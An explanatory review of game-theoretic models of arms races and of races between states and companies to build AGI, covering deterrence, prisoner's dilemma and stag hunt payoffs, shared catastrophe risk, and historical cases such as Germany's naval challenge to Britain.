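In Fearon's 2011 model, arms pile up from one period to the next and states can use them at any time. Two identical states receive an income each period. Each decides whether to spend part of it on one unit of arms, observes what the other has done and then decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender. The winner takes over the loser permanently, and the loser gets nothing more. Each state knows the other's aims.

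If conquest is worth more than the arms it takes, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. An attack fails if the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's is less than *m*. When each state has *a* units, adding one gives a state a ratio of (*a* + 1)/*a*, which is less than *m* once *a* is greater than 1/(*m* − 1).

If *m* = 1.5, an attacker needs three units for every two of the defender's. When each state has one unit, a breakout gives a ratio of 2 to 1, which is more than enough. At two units each it gives 3 to 2, which is exactly enough. At three units each it gives only 4 to 3, so both states stop there. A lower *m* makes attack easier and the race longer.

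| Ratio an attacker needs | Where the race stops |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 unit each |
| 2 to 1 | 2 units each |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 units each |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 units each |
| 1 to 1 | Never |

A "unit" is best understood as whatever a state can build before its rival notices and responds. Better inspection makes the unit smaller, so both states can be safe with fewer weapons.

An arms race like this is rational in Glaser's sense and does not lead to war. In the example with three units, a state that skipped any of the first three rounds would fall to its rival. Both states would still prefer a world without arms, but neither can credibly promise not to exploit an unarmed neighbour. Unlike a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that trusted its rival and lost would not survive to retaliate. Fearon therefore sees no role for treaties that would stop a buildup short of the safe level.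 Treaties that improve inspection are more promising. Joint reductions are too, when weapons are costly to maintain and the safe level has fallen, because a state that cut its forces alone might invite an attack.

The prospect of a long race can itself cause a war. In a fuller version of the model, the result of a war is uncertain and depends on the ratio of forces. In Fearon's example, rescaled so that unarmed peace is worth 1 per period, a unit of arms costs 0.5, the winner of a war gets 1.8 per period afterwards, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. If a state's odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, the race stops at three units each. Racing to that level is worth 0.8645 per period on average, slightly more than the 0.86 the states would expect from building once and then fighting at even odds. If the odds rise with the square of the ratio, so that a small lead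 in arms counts for more, the states would have to build up to six units each. That is worth only 0.77, so they fight at the outset.

These values make conquest unusually attractive. If the winner got 1.2 instead of 1.8, one unit each would be enough in both versions, and fighting would be worth only 0.59. The size of the prize also determines how unequal the states can be before one attacks. Suppose the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces. With a prize of 1.8, a state will attack at once if it builds more than 25% faster than its rival, but with a prize of 1.2 it would have to build more than five times as fast.

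The outcome is less predictable when only one state is greedy. If the security seeker were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no reason to spend money on an army it could not use. But if the greedy state were certain not to arm, the security seeker could save its money too, and would then be open to attack. In equilibrium, each state arms with some probability. Fearon interprets these probabilities as uncertainty about what the particular leaders on the other side will decide, not as leaders choosing at random.

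In each of the five cases he calculates, the race has at least a 97% chance of ending peacefully after the security seeker alone has armed. War becomes more likely if both happen to build first, with a probability from that point of about 2% to 46%. The security seeker can be expected to end up with more arms than the greedy state because only it needs to deter an attack, so a larger arsenal is poor evidence of aggressive aims.

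Fearon also sketches a case in which neither state knows whether the other is greedy. Each has one unit, and two units each would be safe even between greedy states. If a unit again costs 0.5 and the odds of winning equal the ratio of forces, a security seeker should build its second unit if it thinks the chance that the other state is greedy exceeds about 8%. The threshold was 43% in the worked example of Glaser's theory. It is lower here because one round of arming costs little compared with the loss of a country, and because a buildup to two units each does not provoke an attack. When both greedy and security-seeking states build, neither side learns anything about the other's motives from the buildup, so no spiral of hostility follows.

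This version shows a gap in the verbal theory. Jervis and Glaser usually set aside the expense of arms and treat security as the only goal. But if arms cost nothing, a security seeker in this model should always build them, whatever it believes about its rival. The security dilemma then arises only if arming makes war more likely, which requires a further argument. Kydd's spiral model provides one, but it assumes that whoever strikes first has an advantage, and Fearon's model does not include that advantage.

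### When attack becomes very easy

In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states again choose how much to arm and whether to attack, but their arms also affect how they resolve other disputes, so each has a reason to want more arms than it needs for safety. They can agree to limit this competition, but only down to the point where attacking would become better than living in peace. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint, and it depends partly on the spending itself. A state that spends heavily to deter its rival gets less out of peace, so it is more tempted by a war that would end the expense, and its rival needs still more arms to deter it. Both states in the model know each other's aims, so the wasteful spending does not result from misunderstanding.

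In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend this model to study how the two states' welfare changes as attack gets easier. Welfare is the total value of both states' present and future payoffs. Each state divides a fixed income between arms and consumption, then decides whether to attack. If there is a war, the winner takes everything and never has to arm again, and the loser gets nothing.

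When defence has a large advantage, a small amount of arms is enough to deter an attack, and both states do well. As attack becomes easier, they have to spend more to keep the peace, and their welfare falls. Eventually no affordable amount of arms will deter an attack, and they go to war. If attack becomes easier still, welfare starts to rise again, so the relationship between ease of attack and welfare is U-shaped.

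When attack has a very large advantage over defense, who attacks matters more than who has the bigger army, so states spend less on arms. When two armies are equal and neither attack nor defense has an advantage, a state that doubles its army raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67%. If attack instead has a nine-to-one advantage, doubling raises the attacker's chance only from 90% to 95%, and the defender's from 10% to 18%.

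Wars also become shorter as the advantage shifts to attack. Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations, each of which may end in stalemate. They assume that the chance of stalemate is one half when neither side has the advantage (an average of two operations per war), 1 in 11 when attack has a ten-to-one advantage (1.1 operations), and 10 in 11 when defence does (11 operations). Without this assumption about stalemate, spending would not fall if states cared as much about the future as the present, because they would put everything they had into any war they fought.

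Bressler and colleagues' main historical example is Japan. From 1467, hundreds of small states fought one another for over a century, and castles made it hard for any of them to win. Standing armies and siege cannon then allowed three successive warlords to conquer the country, which became peaceful and prosperous under a single government. But Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who completed the conquest in 1590, still had a huge army and promises of new land to keep, and in 1592 he invaded Korea. The war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues use it to show how the cost of keeping an army can lead to war. It also shows that ending a rivalry may benefit the former rivals but harm a neighbour, which a model of two states leaves out.

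The familiar rule that an advantage for attack makes racing worse therefore holds only while the states can still deter each other, when each increase in that advantage makes peace more expensive. Beyond that point war is more likely, but further increases can make it less costly for the two states combined. A state facing an extreme advantage for attack also has less reason to race than Glaser's conditions suggest, because more weapons would do little for it and it is tempted to strike first instead.

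Bressler and colleagues find that the states are best off when defence has a large advantage, and they prefer voluntary union to conquest as a way to end the rivalry. They also warn that leaders have often overestimated the attacker's chances and started wars that lasted for years, as Germany did against the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did against Iran in 1980. The upturn disappears if a state would lose more by fighting than it would gain from even a certain victory. This is probably true of two states with secure nuclear forces, so the result has little bearing on a war between them.

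### Large arsenals and new technology

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) model a missile war between two nuclear states. They conclude that both arms races and disarmament races can lead to peace or to war, depending on where they start and end.

*The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare, 1990) sets out the reasoning for why larger arsenals can make peace more secure. Each state has a level of damage that it would not accept, and attacks only if it expects retaliation to cause less damage than that. When both arsenals are small, neither state can threaten enough damage to deter the other, and each may feel forced to strike first. When only one is large, only its owner can deter an attack. When both are large enough, neither state attacks. Beyond that point, more weapons make peace more secure because they provide a cushion against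 technical surprises.

McNamara thought that 400 weapons would do unacceptable damage if they got through. Suppose that both states have this threshold and that a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's force. A state with 2,200 weapons would have 440 left and could deter its rival. If both sides disarmed to 1,000 each, the victim would have only 200 left, and deterrence would fail. It would also fail if both kept 2,200 weapons but developed missiles accurate enough to destroy 90% of the other's force, leaving 220. Intriligator and Brito find that such a race in quality can make crises less stable. A missile shield has a similar effect.

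A state can also make itself safer by making its weapons harder to destroy. By the same calculation, it would need just 500 weapons if it hid them so well that an attack would destroy only 20% of them. Its safety depends on how many weapons would survive and reach their targets, and racing to build more is often a wasteful way to increase that number.

In this model, states pass through dangerous periods as they arm toward stable mutual deterrence. According to Kugler and Zagare, Intriligator and Brito think that the United States and the Soviet Union did not reach that point until about 1974, after one period when neither could deter the other and another when only the stronger could. The model implies that war was a serious risk in those years. One explanation for why it didn't happen is that the United States was content with the status quo and had no wish to attack. Kugler and Zagare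 reply that this can't explain why the Soviet Union didn't attack China while China's nuclear force was still small. They think luck is the best explanation available under the model. They assume instead that leaders weigh marginal gains and losses, even when the total destruction would be enormous. On that assumption, equal strength can produce either peace or war, and overwhelming strength on one side is safer.

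Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, used the same general framework with different assumptions about attack and deterrence. Most of his versions imply that mutual disarmament to moderate levels would not make war more likely and might make it less likely. In at least one version, mutual deterrence may be impossible at any level of arms. Intriligator and Brito (1986), in *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, replied that a model's results depend entirely on its assumptions. This is a fair defence of their mathematics, but it means neither side had shown what disarmament would do.

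### Where the models agree

These models largely support Glaser's claim that an arms race can happen without foolish leaders. If a rival might use its weapons, a state can end up worse off by refusing to race than by racing. Most of the models also imply that both states would gain from mutual restraint if they could enforce it at a safe level, so a race that is rational for each state is usually not the best outcome for both. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988), which models an international dispute as a series of decisions, concludes that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war or for peace.

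The models differ on what makes a race dangerous. In Kydd's spiral model, the danger comes from what the rival infers from the weapons. In Fearon's, it comes from the expense of reaching a safe level of arms, or from an imbalance on the way there. In Intriligator and Brito's, it comes from a stage at which one or both sides cannot deter an attack. To use these results, a government would have to know which danger it faced, how greedy its rival was, how much a war would cost and how large an advantage an attacker would need. No model can supply those facts, and in Fearon's example a modest change in the value of conquest is enough to turn a war into a peaceful standoff.

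Each model also treats a state as a single decision-maker that carries out its own plans, except that Downs and colleagues allow for imperfect control. None of the models counts the effects on neutral countries. In some of them a war can ruin both sides, but none includes a disaster that the race could cause without anyone attacking. Models of a race to AGI add that possibility.

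## Models of a race to AGI in which both sides can lose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of an AI race in which haste can cause a disaster for every team, including the winner. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance of a disaster depends only on the winner's level of precautions.

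If the teams know each other's capabilities, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead. The chance of disaster is 40% with a lead of 0.6 and 80% with a lead of 0.2. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance with a lead of 0.2 falls to 60%. Knowledge can make disaster more likely. With two bitter rivals whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities. In this model a disaster is never worse than defeat by the most hated rival. Later models drop that assumption, so fear of disaster can outweigh fear of losing.

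### A cost that both sides bear

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries and assumes that one of them will certainly build AGI first. The first to build it gets A, and the other gets B, its gain from adopting the technology later. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either or both race, each country loses c, which represents the harm from loss of control, the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and conflict between the great powers.

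If the rival holds back, a country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while a country that races can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The expected gain from racing is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If this is positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is negative, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and x is 0.3. Racing alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Since first place is worth 80 more than second, this increase is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected payoffs for a shared cost below 16 and for one above it.

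| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back (c = 10)** | 60 | 34 |
| **Race (c = 10)** | 66 | 50 |
| **Hold back (c = 30)** | 60 | 14 |
| **Race (c = 30)** | 46 | 30 |

When the shared cost c is 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because racing would reduce its payoff from 60 to 46. But if the rival races, racing is better by 16 in this model however large c is, because both countries already bear c and holding back would only worsen a country's odds.

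A larger cost can still encourage restraint if the rival might hold back. In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 16/c. This threshold falls from 53% when c is 30 to 16% when c is 100. Katzke and Futerman (2025) also treat the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also implies that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy.

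Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. This gives a country time to respond if its rival starts to race. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose both countries hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that races first has a 10% chance of getting 66 and a 90% chance of a mutual race worth 50. This averages 51.6, less than the 60 it could expect from continued restraint. Restraint can therefore hold even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. It fails if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival can respond, so quick detection helps, as it did in the models of Downs and colleagues.

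Profits earned before AGI arrives can undermine restraint. Suppose that the shared cost is 30 and that each country must keep to one policy until the end. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country can expect nine rounds of earnings beforehand. Racing alone would leave it 14 points worse off when AGI arrives, but an extra 1.6 points of earnings per round would more than make up for that. A government could therefore join a dangerous race for the yearly profits from faster development, even if it would not take the same risk just to finish first.

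### How likely a disaster has to be

The RAND model combines the probability and severity of a disaster in a single number. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats them separately. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and "firing" it are the same action. In his view, a country that discovers its rival has secretly built a controllable AGI has already lost and cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

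In the post's model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. If one side wins and keeps control of its AI, it gets W and the other side gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, the result is a disaster worth −D to both sides. A country that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than mutual restraint when q is greater than W/(W + D).

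If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if a disaster were no worse than winning is good.

A risk above the threshold makes mutual restraint stable, but a country may still need a lot of trust to choose it. When a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and its probability is 11%, a country should hold back only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too. At 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, as noted in the post, but the trust required does. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, a country facing a 20% risk would need to be 62% sure that its rival would hold back, not 44%.

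Deadlock appears when a disaster is unlikely and a country expects to gain from the race itself. Suppose that winning is worth W and losing is worth −W/2. Ignoring the risk of disaster, an even race is worth W/4 on average. If a disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint when the risk is below about 2.7%. Between 2.7% and 10%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

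A country that expects to win can have the preferences of deadlock even if its rival does not. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country with a 75% chance of winning prefers a race to mutual restraint when the risk that both sides lose is below about 5%, while its rival would prefer that neither country build AGI.

These thresholds depend on a ratio that nobody can measure. A reader of the post objected that the benefit of winning could be as great as the harm of a disaster, at least to someone who values what a victor could do with the resources of the universe. The reader added that a leader might hope AI would save them from ageing and death. For such a person the threshold could be close to Ash's 50%, so a government's choice may depend on whose values it acts on.

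The post also assumes that mutual restraint means nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the RAND model one country still builds AGI, but more carefully. A government might accept one of these arrangements and reject the other, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

### Why a greater disaster might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the end of the race, when each of two countries must decide whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. More safety research would make the AGI more likely to be safe, but it takes time. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, I the cost of the investment and D the loss each country would suffer in a disaster. If the country that deploys first gets all of V, it can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The country that waits and is beaten can expect −(1 − π)D, because it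 would suffer the disaster too.

The term for the disaster is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out. Deploying is better than being beaten whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. Tan compares this threshold with the values at which deployment would be worth its expected cost to the country that deploys and to both countries together. The table gives all three thresholds for an 80% chance of safety and an investment of 10.

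| Lowest value of AGI at which | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploying beats being beaten** | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| **Deploying is worth it for the deployer** | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| **Deploying is worth it for both together** | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the first two rows the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 20 and each side would lose 100 in a disaster, the country that deploys first can expect to lose 14 and the other 20, so each would rather go first. A greater potential disaster widens this range without making either country less eager to win. Even the bottom row understates the problem, because it leaves out people in all other countries.

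Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that decides not to launch a first strike usually remains at peace, so the harm from a war counts only against striking. In Tan's model of this choice, the prize needed to justify a strike rises with the destruction a war would cause.

The argument is correct if a country is sure that its rival is about to deploy an equally unsafe system. That is the situation in the right-hand column of the RAND table, where the rival is already racing. Tan similarly describes the RAND model as covering the period before a race begins, and the newer model as treating the opponent's acceleration as the default. But the comparison that produces the cancellation omits the possibility that neither country deploys, in which case neither loses anything.

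If the rival might wait, the size of the disaster matters again. In the example with AGI worth 20, a country that deploys can expect −14. If it waits, it gets 0 when the rival also waits and −20 when the rival deploys, so waiting is better if the chance that the rival waits is above 30%. If the disaster would cost each side 1,000, deploying yields −194 and waiting while the rival deploys yields −200, so waiting is better if that chance is above 3%. A larger disaster therefore deters deployment unless a country is almost certain that its rival will deploy.

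This also limits Tan's prediction about "warning shots", which are accidents serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. Tan expects warning shots to do little to slow the race, because they only raise each side's estimate of D. They could slow it much more if they also make each government think the other has become more cautious.

Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One is to make a country post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys a system that independent assessors have not certified as safe. Tan concedes that the ideal amount, twice the loss that a disaster would cause each country, is more than anyone could pay. It would also be hard to find an authority that could collect it from a great power. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the benefits. In the example where a disaster causes each side a loss of 100, a 40% share would make the countries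 start to rush at 62.5, the level that suits both together, instead of at 12.5.

### When the shared cost does not cancel

Rivals may disagree about whose system would be safer. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%. If a disaster would cost 100, the value at which the country prefers to deploy first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Tan calls this extra motive to deploy first a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the governments most worried about AI could be in the greatest hurry. If the country instead gave its rival's system an 85% chance of being safe, the value would rise to 18.75. Governments that distrust each other are unlikely to rate a rival's system as safer, but they might if an outside body had tested both.

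Two racers may also be more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge would change their game. In their example, racing improves a country's position by 16 whatever the rival does, so a country should start or join a race only if that step adds less than 16 to the loss both countries share.

Suppose one racer lowers both countries' payoffs by 10 and a second racer lowers them by another 20. A country then gets 66 if it races alone, 60 if neither races, 34 if only its rival races, and 30 if both race. This is a game of Chicken, in which a country that is sure its rival will race should hold back. Each country would like to be the only racer, so each may try to convince the other that it will not stop. If the first racer also lowered payoffs by 20, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

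A second racer might add risk, for example by causing its own accident or by continuing to work on an unsafe system after losing. In a comment on the LessWrong post, its author remarks that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, mutual restraint might be the only stable outcome at some levels of risk. This depends partly on whether the winner could and would stop the loser's project.

The result also changes if the disaster depends only on the winner's haste, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. Abraham and colleagues instead assume that both countries suffer the full loss even when the careful one wins. Without that assumption, a country that holds back against a racer has a 30% chance of winning and so avoiding the disaster. In the example, holding back is then the better reply to a racer if the loss exceeds about 53. The claim that restraint is never worthwhile once the rival has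 started racing therefore depends heavily on this simplification.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the same question for companies rather than states. Each company's research adds to the danger they all face, so a company that slows down makes itself somewhat safer. It still races because it wants to win and bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's main scenario, three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared speed limit would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

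Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that most of the pressure to race in this scenario comes from the prize for finishing first. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard over the whole period by 0.083. Without a contest for first place, impatience and bearing only a third of the danger would lead each company to refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Sharing the prize, as Tan proposes, would address the pressure to race more directly than a warning about the danger would.

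Slower development is not always safer in Gan's model. If most of the danger comes from having a powerful system in use rather than from building a stronger one, delay can add risk by prolonging the exposure. In the main scenario, though, safety researchers learn fast enough to make the extra months worthwhile.

### When stopping makes the rival stop

One country's restraint may also change what its rival does. When one company in Gan's model adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a much stronger response when rivals can see each other clearly. Their model is also about companies, but they note that it may apply to competition between the United States and China.

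In their model, two rivals advance a technology at the same speed until they stop, and a rival that has stopped cannot start again. Going further brings more profit but risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep using what they have built. Suppose another month of development carries a 1% risk of disaster and would raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The company should continue. When the gain falls below the risk, it should stop if its rival has stopped.

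Fudenberg and Koh prove that two rational companies that observe each other perfectly will never go beyond this point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. The incentive is the same in the RAND example with a cost of 30, where a country that sees its rival hold back gets 60 by holding back too and 46 by racing. In Tan's model, a country cannot influence its rival in this way, because the rival deploys as soon as the country waits.

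The result depends on transparency and trust. If each side takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fast enough detection rules these out, but each side then wants the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a company that suspects its rival may be one that never stops. In a version where both would be better off stopping at once, low trust leads to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, the two may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

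Up to a point, better monitoring can do harm. If a company will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster detection restores the incentive to stop immediately. A government relying on this mechanism would need to know which of these conditions applied and whether it could verify the rival's conduct at all.

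### When one side is ahead

The models discussed so far mostly give the two rivals equal chances. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let one country lead in the race to superintelligence. Each country chooses either to race or to pause, which is slower but safe. They assume a 15% chance of disaster if a country that races wins. A country that pauses can still win, so "pausing" in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt.

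Four other quantities determine what happens. The capability gap sets each side's chance of winning, and technological uncertainty determines how much a given lead or burst of speed improves a country's chances. The winner's advantage is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. The cost of loss of control is the harm from a disaster, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.

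Roussel and colleagues derive the cost of loss of control at which each country would rather pause than race, once for a rival that pauses and once for a rival that races. Comparing these thresholds gives four situations. In "Preemption", both countries race. In "Trust", it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, as in a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. The table shows the thresholds their formulas give for a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty.

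| Leader's chance if both choose the same policy | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| **73%** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| **90%** | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, occurs only when the lead is large. If a leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses, its chance falls to about 67% and the laggard's rises from 10% to 33%. The leader may accept this because the probability of a disaster falls from 15% to 5%, since only a victory by the laggard would now be dangerous. If a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good, each country's policy is its best response to the other's. The laggard gains from the leader's caution, and people elsewhere are safer than in a full race but less safe than if both paused.

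A laggard will not always behave like this. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. For two equal rivals, reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable, from about 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling technological uncertainty has a similar effect. This uncertainty works more like luck, making speed a less reliable way to win. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always wins. Modeling that doubt would require another outcome, in which nobody wins.

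### Whether a small lead is a reason to race

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model in January 2025, many Americans argued that their country had to race harder because its lead had shrunk. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. If both start ten miles away and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

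Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth −2 and cancelling is worth 0. A runner with a 95% chance of winning can expect 0.85 from the race, while a runner with an even chance can expect −0.5. A runner should prefer to cancel if their chance of winning is below two-thirds. Both runners therefore want to cancel when they are evenly matched, but only the one behind does when the other is far ahead. A shrinking lead may make the leader willing to accept an agreement they would previously have refused.

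Several of the papers nevertheless describe racing as more dangerous when the rivals are nearly level. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead makes the leader drop most of its precautions. Roussel and colleagues describe mutual racing as dominant when the rivals are almost level, since a slight increase in speed can then decide who wins, but their formulas support a more limited claim. Between equal rivals, mutual racing can persist even when a disaster would be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win would be good, a higher limit than when one side is clearly ahead. But once a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad, a mutual pause is stable too. Racing is the only stable outcome over the widest range of disaster severity when one side has a moderate lead, because the side behind then has little hope of winning a careful contest.

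These results and the footrace argument answer different questions. Two equal runners may both gain by cancelling the race, but if only one stops, the other is certain to win. Goldstein and Salib accept this, writing that a runner whose only options are winning and losing should "run like mad". Their argument gives a government with a small lead a reason to seek an agreement, but not to stop alone unless it expects its rival to stop in response or thinks a disaster would be worse than defeat.

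Goldstein and Salib also consider races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. An AI race could have momentum if capable systems sped up the development of their successors. A 5% lead might then bring an extra 5% of world output, and a 10% lead an extra 20%. They infer that a country should race harder when it is already well ahead, while two countries that are almost level gain little from each step and can easily match each other.

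This inference depends on the value of a small lead. If the benefits grow gradually and the rival can keep up, a narrow lead is a poor reason to spend more or take more risks. If whoever crosses some threshold first gains control of everything, as Tan assumes, the last small step could be worth more than all the earlier ones, and would be worth most to rivals who are almost level. Momentum can also turn a small early lead into a large one before the other side reacts, which makes the first few steps worth more than their immediate benefits.

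## What past arms races show

The models of arming all depend on an assumption about how the rival would reply. In past arms races the reply is known, so historians can ask whether the state that raced would have been safer with another policy. Pankratz's review of Glaser lists the buildups that Glaser assessed in 2004: the German navy from 1898, the German army from 1912, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal. In GW Research, Glaser calls three races mistakes: Germany's naval race against Britain, Japan's naval competition with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision in the 1970s to build missiles with several warheads each. He concludes that each left the state less secure and that better alternatives were available.

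### Germany's naval challenge to Britain

In 1898 Germany had the strongest army in Europe and a very small navy. According to Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, Germany's position on land was so favourable that Kaiser Wilhelm II could challenge Britain at sea while his army hardly grew. Germany could instead have kept to coastal defence, spent the money on the army, or offered Britain naval restraint in return for an understanding. Britain made tentative approaches about an alliance around that time.

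Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, Germany's navy secretary, wanted a battle fleet. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, explains the "risk theory" behind it. Germany did not have to match the Royal Navy, but it needed enough ships that Britain, even if it won a battle, would lose so many that France or Russia could overpower the rest. Echevarria (2015), in *Strategy and Arms Races*, adds that the political purpose was to make Britain, unable to risk a fight, share power with Germany, perhaps including access to bases and markets. Tirpitz hoped that two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones would be enough.

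Some of this was sensible given the evidence at the time. German output was growing faster than British output, and the Boer War was expensive for Britain. Tirpitz also foresaw a "danger zone", the years when Britain might destroy the new fleet before it was strong enough to be safe, and he hoped to get through them with reassuring diplomacy. Mahnken and colleagues report that in 1907 his adviser Eduard Capelle opposed faster building because Germany "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race".

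Tirpitz's worst error was to assume that Britain would not ally itself with another naval power. Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its main quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. The risk theory depended on the French and Russian fleets being hostile to Britain, but the German buildup helped to make both countries Britain's friends.

Britain also kept its lead in ships. By 1914 it had 29 dreadnought battleships, a new and much more powerful type, and Germany had 17. Germany's strength in dreadnoughts had peaked in 1911 at 64% of Britain's, only just short of the two-thirds that Tirpitz had wanted. Britain still didn't respond with concessions, so a lack of ships can't be the main reason for his failure.

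The fleet also took money from the army, which Germany would need more. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, the focus on battleships led Germany to neglect submarines, which proved more useful in the war. Stevenson considers the naval race a major reason the British government and public accepted war with Germany in 1914.

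Mearsheimer might call the fleet a reasonable gamble that failed. That defence works better for 1898 than for the years after 1907. By then German leaders could see that Britain had found partners, yet they kept building and passed up several chances for a naval agreement. Echevarria's account suggests that Germany wanted influence and prestige as much as safety, so security alone may be the wrong test. But Germany also failed when judged by influence and prestige, since in Echevarria's view its attempt at coercion left Britain in a stronger position.

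### Britain's reply

Huntington says a challenged state has four options: look for allies, arm at once, attack before the challenger catches up, or do nothing for now. He thinks alliances and prompt arming leave room for peace, while delay usually ends in a frantic late buildup that the challenger sees as preparation for war. Britain looked for allies and armed at once. Some senior figures talked of destroying the German fleet in harbour, but the government never seriously considered it.

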